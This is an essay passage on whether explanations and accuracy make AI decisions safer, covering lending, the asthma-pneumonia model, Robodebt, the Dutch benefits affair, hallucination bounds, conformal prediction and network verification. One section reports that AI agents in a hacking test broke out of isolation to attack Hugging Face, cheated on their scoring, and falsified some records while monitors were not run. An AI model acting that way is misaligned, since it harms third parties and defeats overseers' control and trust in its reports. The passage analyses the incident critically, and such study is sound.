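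Suppose two lenders make the same decision about every applicant, but only one gives reasons. Someone who cares only about outcomes should be indifferent between them, at least if the reasons change nothing later on. Vredenburgh and Lazar would say that the lender that gives reasons treats people better. No measurement could settle this disagreement, so their arguments give only limited support to the claim that explanations reduce risk, unless being left without reasons counts as a harm in itself. It is reasonable to count this as a harm, but it is a different kind of harm from a wrong diagnosis.

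A firm could meet some of these demands without explaining any individual output. Buijsman describes proposals, one of them his own, for firms to publish a system's purpose, what it optimises, its performance, its biases and how well human oversight of it works. An applicant could use this information to object to the system as a whole, but not to tell whether it had made a mistake in her case.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

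Buijsman thinks that people who care only about outcomes should want explanations too. His main reason is that an accurate system does not automatically lead to accurate decisions, because there is usually a person between the system's output and the outcome. In experiments, people often ignore good advice from an AI system or follow bad advice.

He also argues that organisations need explanations to correct mistakes. An applicant who knows what data the bank used can point out that it recorded her income incorrectly. If she accepts the data but thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from it, she needs to know its reasoning. Under one proposed procedure, she could suggest a different rule for granting loans, which the bank would test against its own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly where the boundary between approval and refusal lies in an opaque model, so it would be hard to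 say what her rule changed.

Developers have a similar problem. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but most errors have less obvious causes. Buijsman admits that hoping to use explanations for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Even when developers know why a model fails, they can often do little except retrain it.

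Existing explanation methods have mostly failed to improve people's decisions in experiments. Buijsman takes this as evidence that they do not give people real understanding, which he still expects to help. He may be right, and he cites a few studies in which explanations tailored to the task did help. But his argument has a gap, because if every explanation that fails to help is judged not to be a proper explanation, it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. He also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

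His practical proposal avoids much of this difficulty. He would require people to be able to explain the final decision, not the AI system that helped them reach it. This rules out asking a person to approve or overrule an opaque verdict, but it leaves room for AI elsewhere in the process. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results she understands. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and women had further testing if either found something suspicious. One health insurer automatically pays the claims that a model scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI, so every rejection is decided by a person who can explain it.

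The bank could copy the insurer by letting its model approve the 8,650 applicants it rates as safe and having loan officers examine the other 1,350 without seeing their scores. Every refusal would come with a person's reasons. But the bank would have to pay for 1,350 reviews, and the officers might be less accurate than the model. They would also know that the model had not rated any of these applicants as safe, even if the bank described them as complicated cases. People can also give plausible reasons that are not the real ones. An officer who distrusts applicants from a certain neighbourhood may write "insufficient income" instead.

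In the screening trial, if only the AI system finds something suspicious, nobody may be able to tell the woman why she needs more tests, although her doctors can explain the eventual diagnosis. The decision to call her back is already a serious one for her, as Buijsman recognises in noting that false alarms can be very harmful. Perhaps catching more cancers justifies a few anxious weeks, but the proposal works better for the final decision than for the steps that lead to it.

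### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case in favour of explanation comes from American research in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, contained a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

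Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, but this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule that asthma lowers risk would have sent these patients home. The researchers couldn't read the neural network, but it had presumably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, and several colleagues presented readable models in which doctors could find the effect of asthma and correct it.

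Researchers' usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed the danger. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The model predicts 5%, and it is accurate and well calibrated when tested on past patients, because those with asthma all received intensive care too. The prediction becomes wrong only when a hospital relies on it to send asthmatic patients home.

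A defender of accuracy can reply that the model correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who could safely stay at home. On this view, the hospital needed better validation rather than a readable model. The reply has some merit, but reading the rule revealed the problem much faster and without any deaths, whereas validating the model directly for its intended use would have required sending asthmatic patients home and counting how many died.

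Explanation prevented harm here that more of the usual testing would not have prevented. It worked because the rule was about asthma, which every doctor knows something about. If the model had learned an equally dangerous rule about some obscure blood value, the doctors might well have read it and found nothing odd.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. A computer system that used no machine learning compared people's fortnightly income reports to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records. If people did not supply payslips or other evidence to explain a discrepancy, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

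Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. This makes it look as if she concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits, so the government sends her a bill.

The arithmetic is simple enough to explain to anyone, but averaging gives the wrong answer for people with irregular earnings, who are also the people likely to move on and off benefits. Averaging was also unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way. It eventually refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts claimed from over 400,000 people.

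Accurate decisions would have prevented most of the harm Robodebt caused. To make them, the agency would have needed people's actual earnings for each fortnight. It had previously done more to get these figures from employers, but that took staff time, which the scheme was meant to save. In this respect, Robodebt fits the claim that cost is an obstacle to accurate decisions.

Explanation did less to reduce the risk, because officials knew how the system worked and had been told why it was wrong, yet they did not stop. The government's letters did not make the averaging clear, and a plain sentence about it would have helped many people see what was wrong with their bills. But critics had worked out the method by early 2017 and explained the error in public. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals held that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal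 and kept using the method for more than two years. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud and drove many of them into severe debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An algorithm caused only part of the damage, although accounts of the affair often blame it.

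From 2013, the authority scored benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, using a model that learned from past cases. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. For some years the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory. The officials who examined the high-scoring applications did not learn why the scores were high.

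Officials decided what happened next. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the entire benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for a €500 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also treated many parents as deliberate fraudsters, which excluded them from normal repayment plans. In some investigations, they stopped the benefits of everyone who used a particular childcare agency, which did not require a risk score to select individual families.

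The model therefore lacked an explanation, and its accuracy was doubtful too. An explanation might have led an official or regulator to object much earlier to the use of nationality. A perfectly accurate model would have picked out exactly the families with faulty paperwork, and officials would have demanded the full amount from each of them. Officials would have investigated fewer innocent families, and the discrimination might have ended, but a family with a €500 gap in its records would still have owed €10,000 unless the rule itself had changed.

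The affair also poses a problem for Buijsman's proposal. The model chose which files to examine and people made the decisions, so the authority had formally kept the opaque system away from the final decision. An official could have explained a demand for €10,000 clearly and truthfully by saying that the law, as the authority read it, required full repayment. The insurer's arrangement is safer mainly because its model can only decide in a customer's favour, whereas a high score in the Dutch system exposed a family to an investigation that could lead to ruinous penalties.

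### Agents that wrote down what they were doing

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to remain isolated from the internet. OpenAI later gave outside investigators more than a thousand records of what individual agents had done, including their written chain of thought. The *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on these records.

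The agents' written reasoning was very useful to the investigators. It suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. They wrote this reasoning before the harm occurred, and it was explicit enough to make a reader intervene.

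But nobody was reading it in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had automated monitors for its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this sort of behaviour. Still, some monitoring would probably have been much better than none.

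The records were also imperfect evidence. METR estimates that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases it found were small and obvious experiments. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes. Someone with an hour to decide whether to shut a system down could make little use of an explanation that takes a thousand pages to summarise.

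The effect of greater accuracy is less clear. The agents had found the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they were wrong, and could have had full marks by submitting the answers. A more accurate belief would have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. It would also have let them cheat successfully, and OpenAI might have taken their scores as evidence of real skill.

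### Harms from accurate and explained systems

Neither accuracy nor explainability protects against someone who wants to do harm. A fraudster could use an accurate model to find the elderly people most likely to fall for a fake call from their bank. An explanation of each prediction would make the model more dangerous, because he could use it to decide whether to play on a victim's loneliness or her fear of losing her savings. OpenAI warns that as other developers' models become as capable as its own, people may use them deliberately for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. An attacker would prefer a model that was accurate and could explain which weakness to exploit. The safeguards against this are limits on who can use a model and what it will help with.

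A system can also pursue the wrong goal accurately. OpenAI describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and never finished the race. The program was very good at what its designers had rewarded, and a true explanation of its moves would have been that each target earned points. To get it to finish the race, the designers had to reward something else.

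The same thing can happen without any mistake by the designers. Suppose that a lender trains a model to predict which customers will pay the most in late fees, and offers them credit cards first. The predictions are accurate, and the lender explains them honestly in a letter: "We chose you because you often forget to pay on time." Customers would probably be furious, and some would refuse the card, so the explanation would do some good. But many people who need credit would accept the card anyway, and the lender would have no reason to change a model that worked as intended.

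## Proofs about accuracy: what no method can promise

Several mathematical results limit how accurate an AI system can be, so a regulator cannot always prevent harm by demanding greater accuracy. Some of these limits come from the information a system receives, and no amount of computing power would remove them. Others come from how developers train and test their systems, and more money or better methods may overcome them. Each proof depends on assumptions, and the limit it establishes may not hold where those assumptions fail.

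### Identical records, different outcomes

Suppose the bank can use its records to sort its 10,000 loan applicants into three groups but can't tell the people within a group apart. The default rate will be 1% among the 8,000 applicants with strong records, 8% among the 1,500 with middling records and 60% among the 500 with weak ones. That makes 80, 120 and 300 defaulters, or 500 in all, as in the original example.

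A model that uses only these records does best by predicting the more common outcome in each group. It predicts repayment for people with strong or middling records and default for people with weak ones. Its errors are the 200 people with strong or middling records who default and the 200 with weak records who would have repaid. That is 400 errors, or 4%, and no model can do better with the same records.

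Statisticians call this minimum the irreducible error, or Bayes error. If η(x) is the probability that someone with record x defaults, the formula is

minimum error rate = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))],

where E means the average over all applicants. Here it gives 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.04. The minimum is zero only if the records settle the outcome for everyone. A model that gave each applicant her group's true default rate would be perfectly calibrated, and decisions based on it would still be wrong for at least 400 people.

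Data on more past borrowers would help the bank estimate the three default rates but would not change them, though a new kind of information might. Suppose the bank pays to verify people's employment, and this splits the 500 weak applicants into 250 with a 90% chance of default and 250 with a 30% chance. The best model now refuses only the first 250. It makes 25 errors in that group and 75 in the other, so the overall error rate falls from 4% to 3%. The bank could buy more information, with some loss of privacy for its customers, but some borrowers will default because of an illness or job loss that hasn't happened yet.

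In practice, nobody knows exactly how large the irreducible error is. Real files contain so many details that hardly any two are identical, so the bank can't count how often identical applicants turn out differently. A firm whose model is wrong 10% of the time can therefore blame chance, and a regulator would struggle to show otherwise unless a competitor did better with the same data.

### Counting clean tests

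Even if a system almost never fails, someone has to demonstrate that by testing it. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, as with the auditors who checked 300 loan decisions. (The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

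By this rule, the million failure-free miles of Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car would support only a claim of fewer than three failures per million miles, even if each mile were an independent test and traffic never changed.

If a person needs two minutes to check a case, three million checks take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. A large firm could hire enough people to do that. But a lender with 10,000 applications a year would need 300 years to collect the cases, and the economy and the model would both change long before then. The lender could generate artificial applications, but then the bound wouldn't apply to real ones.

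The rule holds only for cases drawn at random from the population the testers sampled. Conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers that include the right one with a stated probability, needs a similar assumption. A fraudster doesn't choose his application at random. If one application in a million fools the model and he finds it, the model will fail every time he applies.

### Facts seen once

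A loan model chooses between two outcomes, whereas a language model can produce almost any statement. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust its behaviour. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that under certain conditions pretraining leads to hallucination even if every training document is true.

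They made the setting easy for the model in other ways too. The world never changes, nobody asks misleading questions, and each document contains at most one fact of the kind they study. These facts are arbitrary, in the sense that nobody could work them out from other facts. One of their examples is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The argument then has three steps:

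1. Suppose the training data contain a million statements of this kind, and 200,000 of them appear exactly once. If you took out one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that no other copy remained. It follows that about 20% of further true statements from the same source will be ones the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
2. A model that generates text is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability occur on average with that probability in real text. Since about 20% of real statements are new, a calibrated model must devote roughly 20% of its output to statements it hasn't seen.
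3. Nearly all unseen statements are false, because there are countless lunches Alexa Wilkins did not have. The training data don't show which of them are true, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

In its simplest form, the result is that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

S is the share of training statements that appear exactly once, M measures miscalibration, F/H is the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. In the example, if there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact, the bound is 0.20 − M − 0.0003 − 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model (M = 0) would therefore be wrong in at least 19% of the statements of this kind it generates. If M were 0.15, the bound would be about 4%, and if M were above 0.193, the bound would be negative and would not rule out any error rate.

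A developer can thus escape the bound by making the model less calibrated. Calibration here concerns how often statements occur in text, so a model that keeps saying "I don't know" is badly calibrated, even though any confidence it states in its answers may still be accurate. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after later training, which OpenAI used partly to reduce hallucination.

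The bound also doesn't require a model to be wrong about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about things it could work out by a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. It therefore doesn't explain some notorious hallucinations, such as the invented court cases that lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting. Kalai and Vempala expect most published work to be mentioned more than once, so they see no statistical need for models to invent references. They suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause, and that letting the model consult a database could help.

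*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It compares generating true statements with the easier task of recognising them. A language model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The classifier is tested on a pool of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. If the model is calibrated and possible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, the model's error rate when generating statements must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate on the pool. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of the pool, for example, roughly 20% or more of what the model generates will be wrong.

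This comparison helps separate errors that better models can remove from errors they can't. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and correctly found one. But no model can work out a birthday that is missing from its training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* draws the same contrast between spelling mistakes, which disappear as models grow, and mistakes about a pet's birthday.

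Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates must hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. By their definition, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose there are a million unseen statements, at most 1,000 of them are true, and each is equally likely to be one of the true ones. Then any unseen statement the model picks has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so on average at least 99.9% of its new statements will be false. More training data may leave fewer facts unseen, but it does not make guesses about the remaining ones more accurate.

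The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This rules out reasoning from known facts to new ones, which is much of what people use language models for. A model that has read about Alexa Wilkins's fish allergy should assign a low probability to the tuna sandwich. The theorem is therefore about models that have no evidence about which unseen statements are true. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on which outputs are true could reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

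Experiments support the general pattern more than the exact numbers. Das and Srivastava trained simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new texts among those generated closely tracked the share that judges rejected as possible reviews. But models this simple often produce gibberish, and it is unclear whether modern models would behave the same way. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, considered turning the bound into an equation for predicting hallucination rates, but the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets, so they studied only the qualitative relationship.

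### Rewards for guessing

Later training may be able to teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers haven't solved the problem yet. Kalai and colleagues think this is because most tests of language models reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

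Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60 and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model guesses on those 40, gets about 12 right and 28 wrong, and scores about 72. The other abstains on them and scores 60, although it never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

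If a model loses L points for each wrong answer, its expected score for guessing is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of three points and 90% with a penalty of nine. In the example, a one-point penalty reduces the guessing model's score from 72 to 44, while the abstaining model's score stays at 60.

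The bank already faces a penalty like this. A default costs it eight times what a repaid loan earns, so L is 8 and the bank should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 8/9, or about 89%. The right penalty is much less obvious for a general-purpose model, because inventing the capacity of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust to it.

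In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. To reduce hallucination, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. Correct answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, and wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%. Most users would probably prefer the result with abstention, but the model would drop ten points on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The other three models also lost accuracy.

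When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Guessing has been proven to maximise the score on such tests, although the result is very simple. The claim that this explains why hallucination persists depends on how developers choose models. The experiment supports that claim only indirectly, but it is plausible because developers compete on these scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem within training, where rewarding confident, detailed answers can push a model towards detailed fabrications. Giving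 models access to web search doesn't remove the incentive, since a model that finds nothing can still raise its expected score by guessing. Changing how tests are scored is cheap compared with training a new model, so cost is probably not the main obstacle to this improvement.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how harmful a wrong answer would be to them. A model that adjusts well to stated penalties may still decline to answer too often or too rarely in an ordinary conversation.

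### Abstention and coverage

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. A system that responded "I don't know" to every question would also make no errors, so the important measure is coverage, the share of questions a system answers.

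For some kinds of questions, no system can answer every one without error. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A system that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore get some wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what happens if the system may also abstain.

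The proof uses two endless lists of questions, A and B, with no question on both. A program can generate each list. The right answer is yes to every question on A and no to every question on B. Logicians have long known of pairs like this that no program can reliably tell apart if it must always finish. A system that answered every question on both lists correctly would tell them apart, so it cannot exist. Any system that never errs must therefore abstain on some of these questions, even though each has a definite answer.

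In fact it must abstain on infinitely many of them, because if there were only finitely many gaps, a programmer could fill them all with a table of answers. The programmer can keep adding to that table whenever somebody settles another question, so coverage can always improve without ever becoming complete.

Imamura's example is arithmetic. The questions in list A are about statements that follow from a standard set of axioms, and those in list B are about statements the axioms disprove. A program could search through every proof until it found a proof or disproof of the statement, and it would never give a wrong answer. But some statements have neither, and for those it would search forever. If the program follows a rule for when to stop and answer "I don't know", it will also give up on some questions that a longer search would have answered, whatever the rule is.

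This result concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often a real system will have to abstain. It also doesn't apply to every part of mathematics. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can answer every question correctly. Nor does the result apply to any finite set of questions, since a table could contain all the answers, although somebody would still have to find them.

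Most systems abstain badly for more ordinary reasons. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten fairly small language models and found internal signals that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. But the models still leaned towards answering about 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small program trained on the relevant internal components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often. Better engineering could therefore remove at least some of these errors.

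Abstention does not help as much when the outcome itself is uncertain. The bank could let its model decide only the 8,000 applications with strong records and refer the other 2,000 to loan officers. Coverage would fall to 80%, and the error rate on the cases the model decides would fall from 4% to 1%. But 80 of those 8,000 people will still default, and the bank cannot tell from the records which ones, so the model can avoid all errors only by referring every application to loan officers.

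### Narrow tasks and checkable answers

A model can still have a very low error rate on a narrow task despite these limits. Suppose the bank uses a model to read the income figure on payslips in a standard format. The correct figure is printed on the page, so if the scans are legible there is almost no irreducible error. About 30,000 random checks without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the model misreads fewer than one payslip in 10,000. At two minutes a check, this would take 1,000 hours, which many lenders could manage. The bank would have to test again if employers changed the format.

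Developers can go further where a program can check each answer before anyone relies on it. If a model gives two factors of a large number, multiplying them shows whether they are correct. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language. The system then releases only the answers that pass and abstains on the rest. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala argue that if a program can detect statements in a summary that the source document doesn't support, the developer can filter them out, so there is no statistical reason for such errors to remain.

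The guarantee covers only what the program checks. If a bank uses a model to write a letter refusing a loan, the program can confirm that every figure quoted in the letter is in the applicant's file, but not that those figures justify the refusal. Nothing can confirm, on the day the bank decides, that the applicant would have failed to repay.

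## Methods that give a guarantee, and the assumptions they need

Some methods guarantee something about an AI system, but always something narrower than the correctness of its decisions. The guarantee may cover an average over many cases, a mathematically specified property, or a single answer that a program can check. Each guarantee depends on assumptions, and it is not always obvious when an assumption fails.

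### Conformal prediction

Suppose a clinic has a neural network that takes a photograph of a patient's skin and gives a probability for each of ten conditions. These probabilities may be badly wrong. Conformal prediction turns them into a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The clinic can follow the procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

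1. Collect 999 past photographs that developers did not use to train the network, each with a diagnosis that doctors have confirmed.
2. Give each photograph a score, which is one minus the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 900th as the threshold. (With n cases and an error allowance of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
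4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the clinic lists every condition to which the network assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the network assigns a patient 60% for a harmless mole, 25% for melanoma and small probabilities for everything else, the list contains the mole and melanoma. For an easy photograph, the list may contain a single diagnosis.

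The method works because, if the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 900 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold (ignoring ties), so the set contains the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

This argument holds for a network of any quality, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the technique needs no assumptions about the model. If the network's probabilities were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, but a typical set would contain about nine of the ten conditions. A better network makes the sets smaller and more useful.

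The 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's patients have dark skin, which was rare in the network's training data. The sets might contain the right diagnosis for only 70% of these patients and for 92.2% of the others. The guarantee would still hold, because 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 92.2% is 90%. The 90% is also an average over possible collections of past photographs. With 999 photographs, the true figure for the clinic's threshold will usually be between 88% and 92%.

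Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to fall short of 90% for difficult groups. They describe a variant that reduces the problem, and the clinic can also calculate a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds require enough confirmed cases from every group, and they protect only the groups the clinic chose to separate. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% for each individual patient and still produce usefully small sets.

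An average can be even more misleading in the loan example, where a system that answers "will repay" for everybody meets a 90% target but misses all 500 defaulters. A lender that cares about defaulters has to set a threshold using past defaulters alone.

The way people use the sets can also cause problems. Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients and acts without a doctor whenever the set contains only one diagnosis, which happens 600 times. About 100 of the 1,000 sets will be wrong. In the worst case, all 100 will be among those 600, and the clinic will misdiagnose about 17% of the patients it treats without a doctor.

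### When new cases differ from old ones

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability: every order of the 1,000 cases (the 999 old ones and the new one) is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the clinic opens a branch where 40% of patients have dark skin, the sets there will contain the right diagnosis only about 83% of the time (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 92.2%). The sets will look the same as before, and the clinic will discover the problem only if doctors confirm enough new diagnoses.

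A clinic that knows how its patients have changed can give more weight to past cases from the group that has grown. This restores the guarantee as long as the link between photographs and diagnoses has not changed. A recession changes the link between a borrower's file and repayment, so a lender would need recent cases instead, but it may take years to find out who defaults. The lender also never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid, so its guarantee provides little assurance about the people it is about to refuse, who are the most likely to demand an explanation.

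Researchers have extended conformal prediction to language models, which have too many possible answers to list. In one approach, the system breaks each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. People check the claims in 999 past answers and record the highest score given to a false claim in each answer. The 900th smallest of these scores becomes the cutoff, and the system deletes every claim scored at or below it from new answers. On average, at least 90% of new answers will then contain no false claims, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones and the checkers made no mistakes.

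The system may have to delete most of an answer to achieve this, and what remains can be true but useless. Exchangeability is also hard to defend for a general-purpose chatbot, because people keep asking it new kinds of questions. The method is more promising for a narrow job, such as answering customers' questions about one bank's mortgages, where the bank can regularly check a fresh sample.

### Proofs about neural networks

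Formal verification proves, without relying on past cases, that a network's output has a given property for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a rule called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a tiny network might take an applicant's income x, scaled from 0 to 1, as its input. One neuron computes A = max(0, x), another computes B = max(0, x − 0.5), and the applicant's score is A − B. The bank wants to prove that the score never falls below −0.1.

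Bound propagation computes the possible range of each neuron in turn. A lies between 0 and 1 and B between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. This bound is too weak to prove the property because it combines the lowest A with the highest B, which no single income produces. The verifier therefore splits the region in two. For incomes up to 0.5, B is zero, so the score is at least 0. For incomes above 0.5, A is at least 0.5 and B is at most 0.5, so the score is again at least 0. Together, these two results prove the property for every income.

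The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, follows the same method but gets tighter bounds by using linear formulas instead of fixed ranges. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of smaller regions at once.

An older approach turns the network and the property into equations for a solver. Each ReLU outputs either zero or its input. Once the solver fixes one of these two cases for every neuron, the remaining equations are linear and easy to solve. But the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as a major obstacle.

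*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids trying most of the combinations. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it runs, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. The solver could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

Its developers tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and chooses one of five advisories. One of the ten properties they checked is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025)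 reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property.

### Why verification can take so long

Better tools have not changed the fact that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds a violation or shows that none exists. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast general method is known.

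One of these problems is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c". A neural network can represent the whole list. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 0 when this condition holds and 1 when it fails. With one such neuron per condition, the sum of their outputs is the number of failed conditions. Extra neurons can rule out values between 0 and 1. Proving that the sum never reaches zero is then the same as proving that the conditions have no solution.

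The competition includes 100 networks built this way, half of them from solvable lists, to test verifiers for bugs. There are about 10³⁰ ways to assign true or false to 100 variables, and each further variable doubles that number, so adding computers helps only a little. But NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and networks that people want to use may be much easier to verify.

Recent results suggest that many of them are. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. In 2025 it settled 2,575 problems from a different set. The networks vary greatly in size, as these examples show:

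| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | No unsafe advisory in a stated situation |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Same class for reworded sentences |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class after tiny changes to pixels |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same class after tiny changes to pixels |
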